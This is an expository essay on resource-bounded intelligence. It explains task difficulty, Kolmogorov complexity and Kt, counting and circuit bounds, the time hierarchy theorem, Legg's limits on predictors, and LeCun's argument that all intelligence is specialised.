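# Resource-bounded intelligence: why a system with finite compute can cover only a small subset of possible tasks

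## Tasks, budgets and difficulty

Resource-bounded intelligence is the ability of an agent to solve problems with limited memory, computing time and energy. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, including people, animals and programs. All of them have such limits, while the set of possible tasks has no obvious end, so each can handle only a small part of it. The argument is mostly about how much this matters for the idea of general intelligence. It draws on computation theory, learning theory and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities.

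People still use the word "general", though. Psychologists speak of general intelligence in humans, and AI researchers speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually with a human being as the model. Some writers think that AGI is already here. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, though he thinks that they still cannot learn from experience. Humans also have obvious gaps in their abilities. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak beside programs that are not particularly hard to write, and that no human can echolocate at a high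 level. No finite system is general if the word means able to do everything, so anyone who calls a finite system general needs to define the word more narrowly.

### A task and a budget

Suppose an agent sees strings of ten bits, such as 0110100111, one at a time and must put each into a red bin or a blue bin. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 such strings. A rule unknown to the agent determines the correct bin for each string, and the agent learns after each choice whether it was correct. Under the first-bit rule, a string belongs in the red bin if it starts with a 1. Under the parity rule, it belongs in the red bin if it contains an odd number of 1s. Under the coin-toss rule, the recorded result of a separate coin toss determines the bin for each string.

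A *task* is a situation together with a rule that determines which behaviour counts as success, to within a stated *tolerance*. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines the tolerance, ε, in terms of an agent's expected score on the task, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent's behaviour is acceptable if this score is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent above has to put at least nine strings in ten into the correct bin.

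The choice of ε strongly affects which programs count as solving a task. One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a test given to dolphins, sea lions and other animals, in which the animal sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. He wrote programs that, instead of counting the dots, sample random points on each panel, check how many land on black, and pick the panel with fewer hits. Such a program scores 0.8675 with 100 points per panel, 0.8495 with 50, 0.746 with 10 and 0.575 with one. Many of the animal studies treat 80% as success, and by that standard 50 points are enough and counting is unnecessary. At a tolerance of 0.1, all four programs fail.

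A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history of inputs. Different programs can need very different resources to carry out the same policy, so Hernández-Orallo uses the word for the program itself. Below, a policy's length or running time means that of the program that carries it out. An agent's *budget* is the memory, computing time and energy it has for a task or set of tasks, and its *coverage* is the set of tasks it solves within that budget. A *task distribution* is a set of weights that determine how much each task counts in an average. If the parity rule has weight 0.9 and the coin-toss rule 0.1, an agent that solves only parity has a weighted average success of 90%. Swapping the weights lowers this to 10% without changing the agent's coverage.

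### Two ways to say that a task is hard

*Difficulty* is a number that rises with the resources needed to solve a task. *Intrinsic* difficulty depends on the task itself and what its solutions require. The first-bit rule needs a program that reads one bit, while parity needs one that reads all ten and flips a switch at every 1. The coin-toss rule very likely needs a list of 1,024 answers, because there are far more rules than short programs. *Extrinsic* difficulty depends on how other agents perform. It can be measured by giving the task to a group and recording how many fail, as psychologists do when they grade test questions.

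Extrinsic difficulty can be measured without knowing the best solution, but it depends on which agents are in the group. Suppose that nine agents out of ten learn the first-bit rule and only three learn parity, so the failure rates are 0.1 and 0.7. If we add ninety copies of a program that can do only parity, the failure rate rises to 0.91 on the first-bit rule and falls to 0.07 on parity, although neither task has changed. This problem is minor for human test-takers but serious for software, because anyone can copy software at will.

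Intrinsic difficulty avoids that problem, but measuring it requires knowing, or at least estimating, the solution that needs the least computation. In practice, researchers often use a proxy instead, such as the size of a maze. The measured difficulty also depends on which operations the machine treats as basic steps. On a machine with a built-in parity instruction, computing parity could be as easy as reading the first bit.

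"Solving" a task can mean either finding a policy or applying it, and Hernández-Orallo distinguishes the two. A child who knows how to add finds 3 + 2 easier than 234 + 998, but the work of learning to add isn't part of either sum. Intrinsic difficulty belongs to a rule over many cases, because a single case has little difficulty on its own. If 0110100111 were the only string that ever appeared, the agent could simply memorise the answer "red", whatever the rule behind it.

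### Program length and running time

To turn "the resources that a solution needs" into a number, theorists borrow two measures of the complexity of strings. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here U is a universal machine, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p. Changing U shifts the value by at most a constant. The measure leaves out running time, and *Algorithmic Thermodynamics (2010)* points out that a very short program is not very practical if it takes a million years to produce an answer.

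*Levin's Kt* puts the time back in. It is the minimum, over programs that produce the string, of program length plus the logarithm of running time. In the form that Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, use, with t for the number of steps and logarithms to base 2,

$$Kt(x) = \min \{\, |p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U \text{ runs } p \text{ and outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps} \,\}$$

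Any rule for the sorting agent can be written as a string of 1,024 bits by listing the correct bin for each of the 1,024 strings in order, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. One awkward rule copies the ten bits into a 200-bit register, applies a fixed scrambling step 2<sup>50</sup> times, and chooses red if the register ends in a 1. We assume that 100 bits are enough to write this procedure down, that there is no shortcut, and that each scramble counts as one step. The program then needs 2<sup>10</sup> × 2<sup>50</sup> = 2<sup>60</sup> steps to produce all 1,024 answers. The alternative is a program that contains the finished list of answers, plus perhaps 26 bits of instructions for printing it.

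| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambler, 2<sup>50</sup> rounds per string | 100 | 2<sup>60</sup> | 100 + 60 = 160 |
| Stored list of answers | 1,050 | 2<sup>10</sup> | 1,050 + 10 = 1,060 |

If no other program does better, the short, slow program gives this rule a Kolmogorov complexity of 100 and a Kt of 160. If the scrambler ran 2<sup>1000</sup> rounds instead of 2<sup>50</sup>, it would need a few more bits and 2<sup>1010</sup> steps, for a total above 1,110. The stored list would then set Kt at 1,060, while the Kolmogorov complexity would barely change. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search (2021)* shows that the Kt of any n-bit string is at least log n, because writing the string out takes n steps, and at most n + log n plus a constant, because a program can always store the string, as the stored list does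 here.

Kt adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time because the sum reflects how long it takes to find the program by search. There are roughly 2<sup>L</sup> candidate programs of length L, so running each for t steps takes about 2<sup>L</sup> × t steps in total. The logarithm of that product is L + log t, so one extra bit of program lengthens the search as much as doubling the running time does. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin 2026, first published in 1984), by Leonid Levin, after whom the measure is named, states the matching result. For any problem whose answers can be checked quickly, trying candidates in order of increasing Kt, instead of increasing length, is the fastest possible method up to a constant factor. (His formula uses natural logarithms, which multiplies every value by about 0.69.)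 The constant can be enormous, so the result is more useful as a justification for the measure than as a practical way to solve problems.

Hernández-Orallo extends both measures from strings to tasks. The Kolmogorov complexity of a task is the length of the shortest acceptable policy, and its Kt is the minimum, over acceptable policies, of length plus the logarithm of the expected number of steps per trial. Both measures depend on the tolerance ε, because it determines which policies are acceptable. If a rule puts half of the strings in each bin, the policy "always red" is acceptable at ε = 0.5, so every such rule is trivially easy at that tolerance.

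Feedback can also greatly change a task's difficulty. A blind search for the stored-list program would have to try roughly 2<sup>1050</sup> candidates. An agent that is told the correct answer after every trial needs only a few lines of code to record each answer and look it up the next time. The answers then take up memory instead of adding to the program's length. Hernández-Orallo measures the program as it stands before the trials begin and does not count memory separately, because using n bits of memory takes at least n steps anyway. This understates the difficulty for an agent with little memory, which is why a budget lists memory separately.

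Kt also doesn't show whether a particular agent can run a particular program within its budget. At a billion steps per second, the scrambler takes more than 36 years to produce its 1,024 answers and the stored list takes about a microsecond, yet the scrambler's Kt is much lower. Kt trades space against time at a fixed rate, whereas a real budget usually caps each separately. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* allows for other rates, and for a term that counts the most memory a program uses while it runs. Someone has to choose which combination suits each agent, and that choice affects which tasks count as difficult.

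### Unsolvable, unaffordable, traded away

"No agent can do everything" can mean three things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

Some tasks are *unsolvable*, meaning that no program of any size succeeds at them, however long it runs. *General Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) defines a task as unsolvable at a given tolerance if its difficulty is infinite, so that no policy with finite resources is acceptable. One example is computing Kolmogorov complexity, since no program can do this for every string. Every rule for ten-bit strings, including the coin-toss rule, is solvable because it has a finite list of answers, and some program contains that list. A task can be unsolvable only if the number of possible inputs has no limit.

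Other tasks are solvable, but not within the agent's budget. Suppose the sorting agent must apply the scrambling rule with 500 bits of storage and a day of computing per string, at a billion steps per second. The list of answers does not fit into its storage, and the scrambler fits but needs about 13 days per string. More ingenuity sometimes helps, but not always. Goldberg and colleagues cite the time hierarchy theorem, which proves that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time, that is, in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For other problems, this is unknown. Kt, for example, can be computed in exponential time, but whether polynomial time would be enough has been an open question for decades.

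A task is *traded away* when the agent could solve it within its budget, but only by giving up others. For example, if the storage is enlarged to 1,500 bits and the agent is given two coin-toss rules from separate sets of tosses, it can store either list, at about 1,050 bits, but not both, which together need nearly 2,100. The parity rule and its exact opposite don't conflict in this way, because a program for one needs only a bit or so more to do the other. The resources needed for a set of tasks can therefore range from barely more than its most demanding task needs to the sum of what all the tasks need separately, depending on what they have in common.

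Hernández-Orallo gives a numerical example of the same effect, with scores in place of storage. An easy task and a hard task each make up half of a mixture. One policy that needs few resources scores 0.8 on the easy task, and another scores 0.4 on the hard one, so a program that switches between them averages 0.6. If the tolerance for the mixture is 0.4, that average is acceptable, and the agent gains nothing by using more resources on the hard task. The margin depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the easy task made up 90% of the mixture, the average would rise to 0.76 with no improvement on the hard task.

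The dispute over human generality depends on these differences. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believes the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that with finite memory, time and attention "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". His claim is about which problems are solvable and theirs is about which ones people have the resources to solve, so both could be true. Unsolvable tasks limit every agent alike, so they explain little about how one finite agent differs from another. The more informative tasks are those that exceed an agent's resources and those that it gives up in favor of others.

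Four views of what these limits mean for intelligence have taken shape:

- All intelligence is specialised, the human kind included, and calling any of it general is a mistake.
- A finite system can be general without being universal, because what counts is the range of things that it could learn.
- Generality means covering tasks of every kind up to some level of difficulty, and a modest agent can have it.
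- Intelligence is the best use of a given budget, so the standard for an agent is the best program that its own machine could run.

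## Mathematical limits on what a finite system can cover

The claim that a finite system covers only a small share of possible tasks comes from a count. Take the simplest sort of task, in which an agent sees n bits and must answer yes or no. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, and a rule may give either answer to each of them, which makes 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> possible rules. Suppose that learning or programming can change k bits of the agent's memory, while the rest of the agent stays fixed. Those k bits have 2<sup>k</sup> possible configurations, and each configuration carries out one rule. However well the agent learns, it always ends up in one of these configurations, so its share of the possible rules is at most

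$$\frac{2^k}{2^{2^n}} = 2^{\,k-2^n}$$

With n = 3 there are 8 inputs and 256 rules, and an agent with four bits of memory can carry out at most 16 of them. Which 16 depends on how its designer uses the bits. In a *parity machine*, three of the bits select which input bits to look at, and the machine answers yes if an odd number of those are 1s. The fourth bit reverses the answer. A *tally machine* counts the 1s in the input and stores one answer for each possible total, from zero to three. The parity machine can carry out "yes if the first bit is 1", which the tally machine cannot, and the tally machine can carry out "yes if at least two bits are 1s", which the parity machine cannot. They share four rules (always yes, always no, yes if the number of 1s is odd, yes if it is even), so together they cover 28 of the 256. A better design can make the 16 rules more useful but cannot increase their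 number.

Covering every yes-or-no rule on n input bits takes 2<sup>n</sup> bits of memory, enough to store an answer for each input, and that number doubles with every extra input bit. A trillion bits of memory is enough for all the rules on 39 input bits but too little for 40. A black-and-white picture of seven by seven pixels has 49 input bits, so covering every rule about such pictures would take about 563 trillion bits. The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses a count of this kind to argue that human intelligence is specialised. The memory required doesn't depend on speed, so a faster machine with the same memory can't cover more rules.

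### Allowing for errors

An agent may not need the right answer every time. The tolerance ε is the share of inputs on which it may be wrong. With n = 3 and ε = 1/8, each configuration covers the rule it carries out exactly and the eight rules that differ from it on one input. Sixteen configurations therefore cover at most 16 × 9 = 144 rules. The parity machine reaches this maximum because any two of its rules disagree on at least four inputs, so no rule is covered twice. Some of the tally machine's rules differ on only one input, so its configurations cover some of the same rules, and it covers 112 in total. With ε = 2/8, both machines cover all 256 rules.

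That looks like a way out, but it does not survive larger inputs. For ε up to one half, the number of rules within ε × 2<sup>n</sup> mistakes of a given rule is at most 2 to the power H(ε) × 2<sup>n</sup>, where H is the *binary entropy*:

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Roughly, H(ε) is the number of bits per input that it takes to record which answers are wrong. It rises from 0 when ε is 0 to 1 when ε is one half. Multiplying by the 2<sup>k</sup> configurations and dividing by the number of rules gives the share covered:

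$$\text{share} \le 2^{\,k-(1-H(\varepsilon))\,2^n}$$

(For n = 3 and ε = 1/8 this formula gives a value above 1, so it is too loose to be of use there, and the exact count of 144 is better.)

Now take n = 20, so that there are 1,048,576 inputs, and give the agent 100,000 bits of memory. If it must always be right, its share is at most 2<sup>−948,576</sup>. If it may be wrong on 10% of inputs, H(0.1) is about 0.469, the exponent becomes 100,000 − 0.531 × 1,048,576, and the share is at most about 2<sup>−457,000</sup>. Errors have halved the exponent and the share is still zero for any practical purpose. Setting the exponent to zero gives the least memory with which the agent could possibly cover every rule on 20 bits:

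| Wrong answers allowed | Least memory for all rules, in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 |
| 30% | 124,000 |
| 40% | 30,000 |
| 50% | almost none |

With 100,000 bits, no agent can score much above 68% on every rule. The last row is trivial because one of "always yes" and "always no" is right at least half the time, and choosing between them takes one bit.

These limits depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every input matters equally. If only about a million of the possible seven-by-seven pictures ever turned up, the figures for n = 20 would apply instead of those for n = 49. The second is that every rule counts as one task, whether or not anyone would want it done. The no-free-lunch theorems, which compare learning methods across all possible tasks, also depend on how tasks are weighted, though they hold for any amount of compute.

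### Almost every rule needs a large circuit

Memory is one measure of the resources a rule requires, and the size of the smallest circuit that computes it is another. Claude Shannon proved in *Synthesis of Switching Circuits* (1949) that for large n, almost all rules on n bits need circuits with about 2<sup>n</sup>/n or more relay contacts, which are switches that open or close when an electrical signal arrives. The share of exceptions shrinks to zero as n grows.

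His proof also works by counting. There are fewer than (6K)<sup>K</sup> ways to connect K contacts, and at most (2n)<sup>K</sup> ways to assign inputs to them, since each contact responds either to one of the n input bits or to its opposite. When K is near 2<sup>n</sup>/n, describing a circuit therefore takes about n bits per contact, or about K × n bits in total. An arbitrary rule takes 2<sup>n</sup> bits to describe, so if K × n is noticeably less than 2<sup>n</sup>, there are too few circuits to compute all the rules.

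*Boolean Function Complexity* (Jukna, 2012) gives the same bound for circuits built from the AND, OR and NOT gates of digital electronics. It also gives Oleg Lupanov's 1958 result that, for large n, every rule has a circuit only slightly larger than 2<sup>n</sup>/n. A typical rule therefore needs nearly as many gates as the hardest one. An inequality in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) shows that, for n = 20, circuits need about 49,700 gates to compute even 1% of the rules. Aiming for one rule in a million instead lowers that figure by less than one gate. By contrast, computing the parity of 20 bits takes only 76 gates, four for each of 19 comparisons.

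The count shows that nearly all rules are hard, but not whether any particular rule that someone cares about is among them. Shannon compared this to transcendental numbers, which solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Almost all numbers are transcendental, but it is difficult to prove that a given number is. More than sixty years later, Jukna wrote that nobody could yet prove that a specific rule of interest needs more gates than some fixed multiple of n.

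Shannon also noticed that circuits in practice were very different from those his theorem described. Relays in telephone equipment carried perhaps seven or eight contacts on average, and almost none carried more than twenty. His explanation was that engineers have some freedom to choose simple rules, and that most of what they want breaks down into smaller parts. By his formulas, an arbitrary rule on 20 bits takes up to about 105,000 contacts. If the rule only combines the results of two rules on ten bits each, about 800 are enough. He then proved that the share of rules that break down in this way goes to zero as the number of bits grows.

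A rule that needs a huge circuit also needs a long program, a long running time or some of both. Beame and Sabharwal cite a 1979 theorem by Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer that implies this. It shows that a program that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit of at most a constant times T log T gates, where the constant depends on the program. Levin's Kt measures the same trade-off between program length and running time.

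### More time solves more problems

The counting bound concerns inputs of a fixed length. When inputs can be of any length, a single program has to handle all of them, and a finite list of answers cannot cover them. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that allowing enough extra running time makes more problems solvable. If f and g are two time limits that depend on the input's length n, and g grows faster than f × log f, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable within g(n) steps but not within f(n). For example, some problems can be solved within n<sup>3</sup> steps but not within n<sup>2</sup>.

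The proof constructs such a problem by *diagonalisation*, which means building something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. The list here contains all programs that finish within f(n) steps, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Write a program, Contrary, whose input is the description of some program M.
2. Contrary runs M on M's own description for up to f(n) steps. If M answers yes in that time, Contrary answers no. In every other case it answers yes.
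3. Contrary itself takes more than f(n) steps, because it has to imitate M and keep count. An efficient imitation adds a factor of about log f(n), so Contrary stays within the larger limit.
4. Suppose that some program P always gives the same answers as Contrary and finishes within f(n) steps. Run Contrary on the description of P. P finishes in time, so Contrary gives the opposite of P's answer, and the two differ after all.

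No such P can exist, so Contrary solves a problem that no program solves within f(n) steps. (A full proof also pads P's description with idle instructions, so that the input is long enough for fixed overheads not to matter.)

An agent that keeps getting more time can therefore keep solving more problems, and no time limit of this kind is enough for every solvable problem. The theorem applies only to limits f(n) that a machine can compute in roughly f(n) time, which include ordinary limits such as n<sup>2</sup> or 2<sup>n</sup>. For some strange limits that don't meet this condition, even exponentially more time solves nothing new. A similar theorem holds for memory. For circuits, the increase occurs at each input length separately. Jukna gives a proof that quadrupling the permitted number of gates always lets circuits compute new rules, up to nearly the size at which they can compute every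 rule.

Unlike the count, the theorem does not show what share of problems is out of reach. It does mean in practice that no general method can predict programs' answers much faster than running the programs, because Contrary could use such a method to finish too early.

### Every predictor has a blind spot

Prediction is a better test of general ability than fixed yes-or-no rules, because the agent can learn from what it has seen. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asks how general a predictor can be. He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that takes the sequence so far as input and always returns a guess at the next symbol. It *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data. Complexity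 here means Kolmogorov complexity, and the comparisons below hold up to a constant that does not depend on the sequence or the predictor.

Legg shows that every predictor is wrong at every step on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. The sequence is generated by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite of its guess. If a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat, this method produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, a very simple sequence. Guessing at random does not help much, because a generator can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely symbol each time, which holds the predictor's success rate to about one half.

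A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n. By the argument just given, it fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, and that sequence must have complexity greater than n. So even if the tasks are restricted to simple ones, an arbitrarily simple predictor can't cover them all.

A complex sequence can still be easy to learn. A program that always guesses 0 eventually learns any sequence that ends in 0s forever, even if the sequence begins with a billion bits of noise. But Legg proves that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than about n bits can learn. He combines all the shorter predictors into one that always copies whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, and makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of the combined predictor's guess. Whichever predictor is ahead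 is wrong each time, so all of them make infinitely many mistakes.

Legg shows how to build a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is itself not much longer than n bits. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever rather than stopping or getting stuck. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough output to include that symbol. It then follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. After enough symbols, only correct programs still match. Storing h takes about n bits, so the predictor's complexity is about n plus a small multiple of log n.

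Legg concludes that powerful predictors are necessarily complex, but his construction needs little storage. For n = 1,000, it takes about 1,021 bits plus some fixed code, less than a short email. The difficulties are finding h, which no program can compute for every n, and the running time. Some n-bit programs run for a very long time before printing their first symbol, and the predictor has to wait for all h of them. The longest wait grows faster with n than any computable function.

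Another of Legg's predictors avoids both problems and has a fixed length. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each and predicts the next symbol using the first program that matches those seen so far. It learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol within 2<sup>n</sup> steps once n is large enough. That includes any sequence that anyone could realistically generate for long. The predictor runs about 2<sup>n+1</sup> programs per guess, so each guess takes about 4<sup>n+1</sup> steps. At a billion steps per second, a guess takes 73 minutes after 20 symbols, 146 years after 30, and about 150 million years after 40.

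So the lower limit on size matters only for sequences that are themselves practically impossible to compute. For realistic sequences, a short program is general enough if it has unlimited time, but real systems don't. Legg points out that his argument carries over to measures of complexity that include time or memory, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra time or memory. A predictor that spends one second on each symbol will fail on some sequence that takes barely more than a second per symbol to generate. This version of the result applies most directly to agents with limited compute. It also extends beyond prediction, since an agent that acts for rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. But the sequence in the proof comes from a generator that runs a copy of the predictor, and the proof gives no reason to expect such sequences except from an opponent who has that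 copy.

Legg's last theorem limits what a formal system can prove about predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that the system cannot prove any true statement of this kind for any n above m. The argument uses a short program that searches through all proofs in the system until it finds one for a given n, then prints the predictor that the proof is about. This search program needs only about log n bits plus a constant, so the predictor it prints has a description of that length too. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of about n, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

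Legg takes this to mean that beyond a certain level nobody can find these predictors by mathematics, and that building very general ones must become mainly experimental. Someone could still find such a predictor by trial and error and use it successfully, but could not prove, within the chosen system, that it learns everything it is supposed to learn. The theorem covers only guarantees for *all* sequences up to a given complexity, including those that take extremely long to compute. It does not rule out guarantees for sequences that can be computed within a time limit, and Legg proves one for his fixed-length predictor.

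### One program per task, or one program that reads descriptions

In the counting bound, each rule needs its own memory configuration. A general-purpose computer avoids this requirement by taking the program as part of its input. Legg's definitions include such a machine, U(p, x), which takes a program p and an input x and returns p's output on x.

A three-bit rule can be described by listing its eight answers. Suppose a device has eleven input bits, eight for this list and three for the situation, and looks up the answer for that situation. It can carry out all 256 rules without changing its memory. The information about the rule is still necessary, but it comes from the input.

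A finite agent that can read descriptions of rules still can't cover every rule, because the count applies to descriptions as well as to configurations. If the agent has room for descriptions of up to d bits, there are fewer than 2<sup>d+1</sup> of them, and each specifies at most one rule. An agent with room for 100,000 bits misses nearly all rules on 20 bits, because most of those rules have no description much shorter than a million bits.

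An agent needs less memory to handle many tasks if the instructions are stored elsewhere and supplied with each task. Suppose there are a thousand tasks, each requiring a 1,000-bit program, and the programs have nothing in common. An agent that stores all the programs needs a million bits. An agent that receives each program when the task comes up needs 1,000 bits and an interpreter. Similarly, the sorting agent with 1,500 bits of storage could hold either of two coin-toss lists but not both. If the right list comes with each task, the agent can use the same storage for any number of coin-toss rules, one after another.

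The interpreter also adds little running time. The efficient simulation that Contrary uses slows a program of T steps by a factor of about log T, times a constant that depends on the program. For a billion steps, log<sub>2</sub> T is about 30. A dedicated machine is faster, but not by enough to make reading descriptions pointless.

Even when the description includes a complete method, the description must fit in the agent's available space and the method must finish in time. The scrambling rule, for example, has a short program, but it takes days to run on each string. The time hierarchy theorem implies that raising the time limit makes more tasks solvable but always leaves others out of reach.

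Often, though, a description states only what counts as success, and the agent has to find a method. If it can check candidates quickly but doesn't know where to look, it faces the blind search that Kt measures. At a billion steps per second, finding a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about 18 minutes, while finding a 60-bit program with the same running time takes more than 36,000 years. An agent that searches blindly can therefore handle only tasks with very short solutions, even if it could easily run much longer ones.

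## The view that all intelligence is specialised

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, draws the broadest conclusion from these limits, that no intelligence is general. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that "general intelligence" makes no sense as a concept because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called people's belief in their own generality "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

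In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in every domain. But he wouldn't call either humans or those machines general. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which he takes to show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

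### A million nerve fibres

LeCun supports this with a calculation about eyesight. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either active or inactive, the brain receives a string of a million bits, and recognising a pattern means computing a yes-or-no function of that string. By the count in the previous section, there are 2<sup>2<sup>1,000,000</sup></sup> such functions. LeCun estimates that the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits for each. That makes 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so the brain can represent at most 2<sup>3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> functions.

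The arithmetic is right. The exponent for the possible functions, 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, has 301,030 digits, and the exponent for the brain has 16. LeCun gave an earlier version in *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from his time at Facebook, but he put the number of functions at 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which is actually the number of possible inputs. With that number the argument would fail, because a million bits are enough to tell 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> functions apart, and the brain has billions of times more than that.

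The figure of 32 bits per synapse is a guess, and arguably a low one. A full description of the brain would also record which neuron each synapse leads to, which takes about 37 more bits per synapse if there are a hundred billion neurons. The extra bits make little difference. With LeCun's figure, the brain could store any function of 51 of the million fibres, and with the larger figure, any function of 52. A memory with one bit for each atom in the observable universe (around 10<sup>80</sup>) could store any function of 265.

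Every physical system is therefore specialised in this sense, which is what LeCun wants to show. But the count can't be used to compare systems, because a thermostat, a brain and a computer the size of the universe all cover a share of the possible functions that is practically zero. LeCun does make such comparisons. In the podcast, he starts to say that humans are "only slightly more general than" something before the interviewer cuts in. He would need other evidence to support that comparison.

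The podcast also has a thought experiment that is more informative about brains. Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that connects the fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun predicts that the child would never see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart in the brain.

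The problem would be the brain's local wiring rather than its memory. Recording how the device reorders the fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, a tiny fraction of what LeCun allows the brain. If a layer of a million neurons receives the signals and each neuron connects to a hundred neighbouring fibres, the layer needs 10<sup>8</sup> connections. If each neuron connected to every fibre, their order would make no difference, but the layer would need 10<sup>12</sup> connections, ten thousand times as many. Local wiring works well as long as nearby points in a picture are related. This is specialisation in the ordinary sense of doing some tasks better at the expense of others. However, LeCun reports no experiment, and how badly the child would see depends on how far a young brain can rewire itself.

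### Unlimited paper

LeCun concedes that a brain with unlimited paper is Turing complete, which means it can carry out any program. A person can follow a program's instructions by hand and use the paper as memory. Demis Hassabis bases his argument that brains are general on a similar point.

The concession does little to weaken LeCun's argument. A very simple device can also carry out any program if it has unlimited tape, so Turing completeness doesn't set brains apart. Turing completeness also doesn't take time into account. At one step per second, a person would need almost 32 years without sleep to carry out a program of a billion steps, which a computer can finish in about a second. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, however, think it far from obvious that the brain itself is even approximately Turing complete.

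### Blind spots and chess

LeCun argues that people feel general, despite being specialised, because they can't imagine tasks that lie outside their comprehension. He compares this to a container of gas. People usually know only a few numbers about the gas, such as its pressure, volume and temperature, while a full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy. He says the molecules' motion may have a great deal of structure that humans aren't wired to perceive. In *Learning Abstractions*, he makes the same point about complexity, arguing that any measure of it will class almost everything as random, except for a tiny number of things it treats as simple.

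This could explain why people would miss their own blind spots, but it isn't evidence that they have any. That evidence has to come from other animals, or from machines that outperform people. LeCun's favourite example is chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as walking, planning, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. They argue that both are circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do. Against the claim about ordinary adults, they also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, like walking, and do well at things people find hard, like chess. Humans find walking easy because their ancestors needed it to survive, so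 a task may feel basic to us more because of our evolution than because of the task itself.

Against the claim about training, the paper offers Magnus Carlsen's weakness beside chess programs. LeCun himself mentions a $30 gadget that beats most people. He blames the brain's slow speed and small memory for searching through possible moves. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, there are some 1.8 billion ways to play the next six moves, three for each side, and nobody can hold these in mind. (Most chess programs don't hold them either. They follow one line at a time, so speed probably explains more of the gap than memory.)

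Still, losing to a better player is different from being unable to learn the game. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term "narrow AI", used it for systems that perform a specific function at human level or better. These systems rank below humans on the usual scale because they can do so few things. Carlsen's losses show that humans have a low ceiling at chess, but people who call humans general usually mean the range of things humans can do. Whether chess counts as a gap in human coverage depends on the tolerance, since nearly everyone can learn to find a legal move but nobody can learn to draw with the best program.

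### Energy and planning

The paper also gives reasons to expect specialisation in any system with limited resources. One is that a system that directs its energy at a finite set of tasks should do better at them than a system that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the energy for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. For example, a thousand units of energy split evenly over ten tasks gives each task 100 units, but split over a million tasks it gives each a thousandth of a unit.

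If each task needs at least one unit of energy, a system with a thousand units can cover at most a thousand tasks, however it divides them. It could give every task some energy by spending half on one task, a quarter on the next, and so on, but almost all of them would get less than one unit. This argument assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others, and that the system has to prepare for all its tasks in advance. An agent that learns each task when it comes up spends energy only on the tasks it meets.

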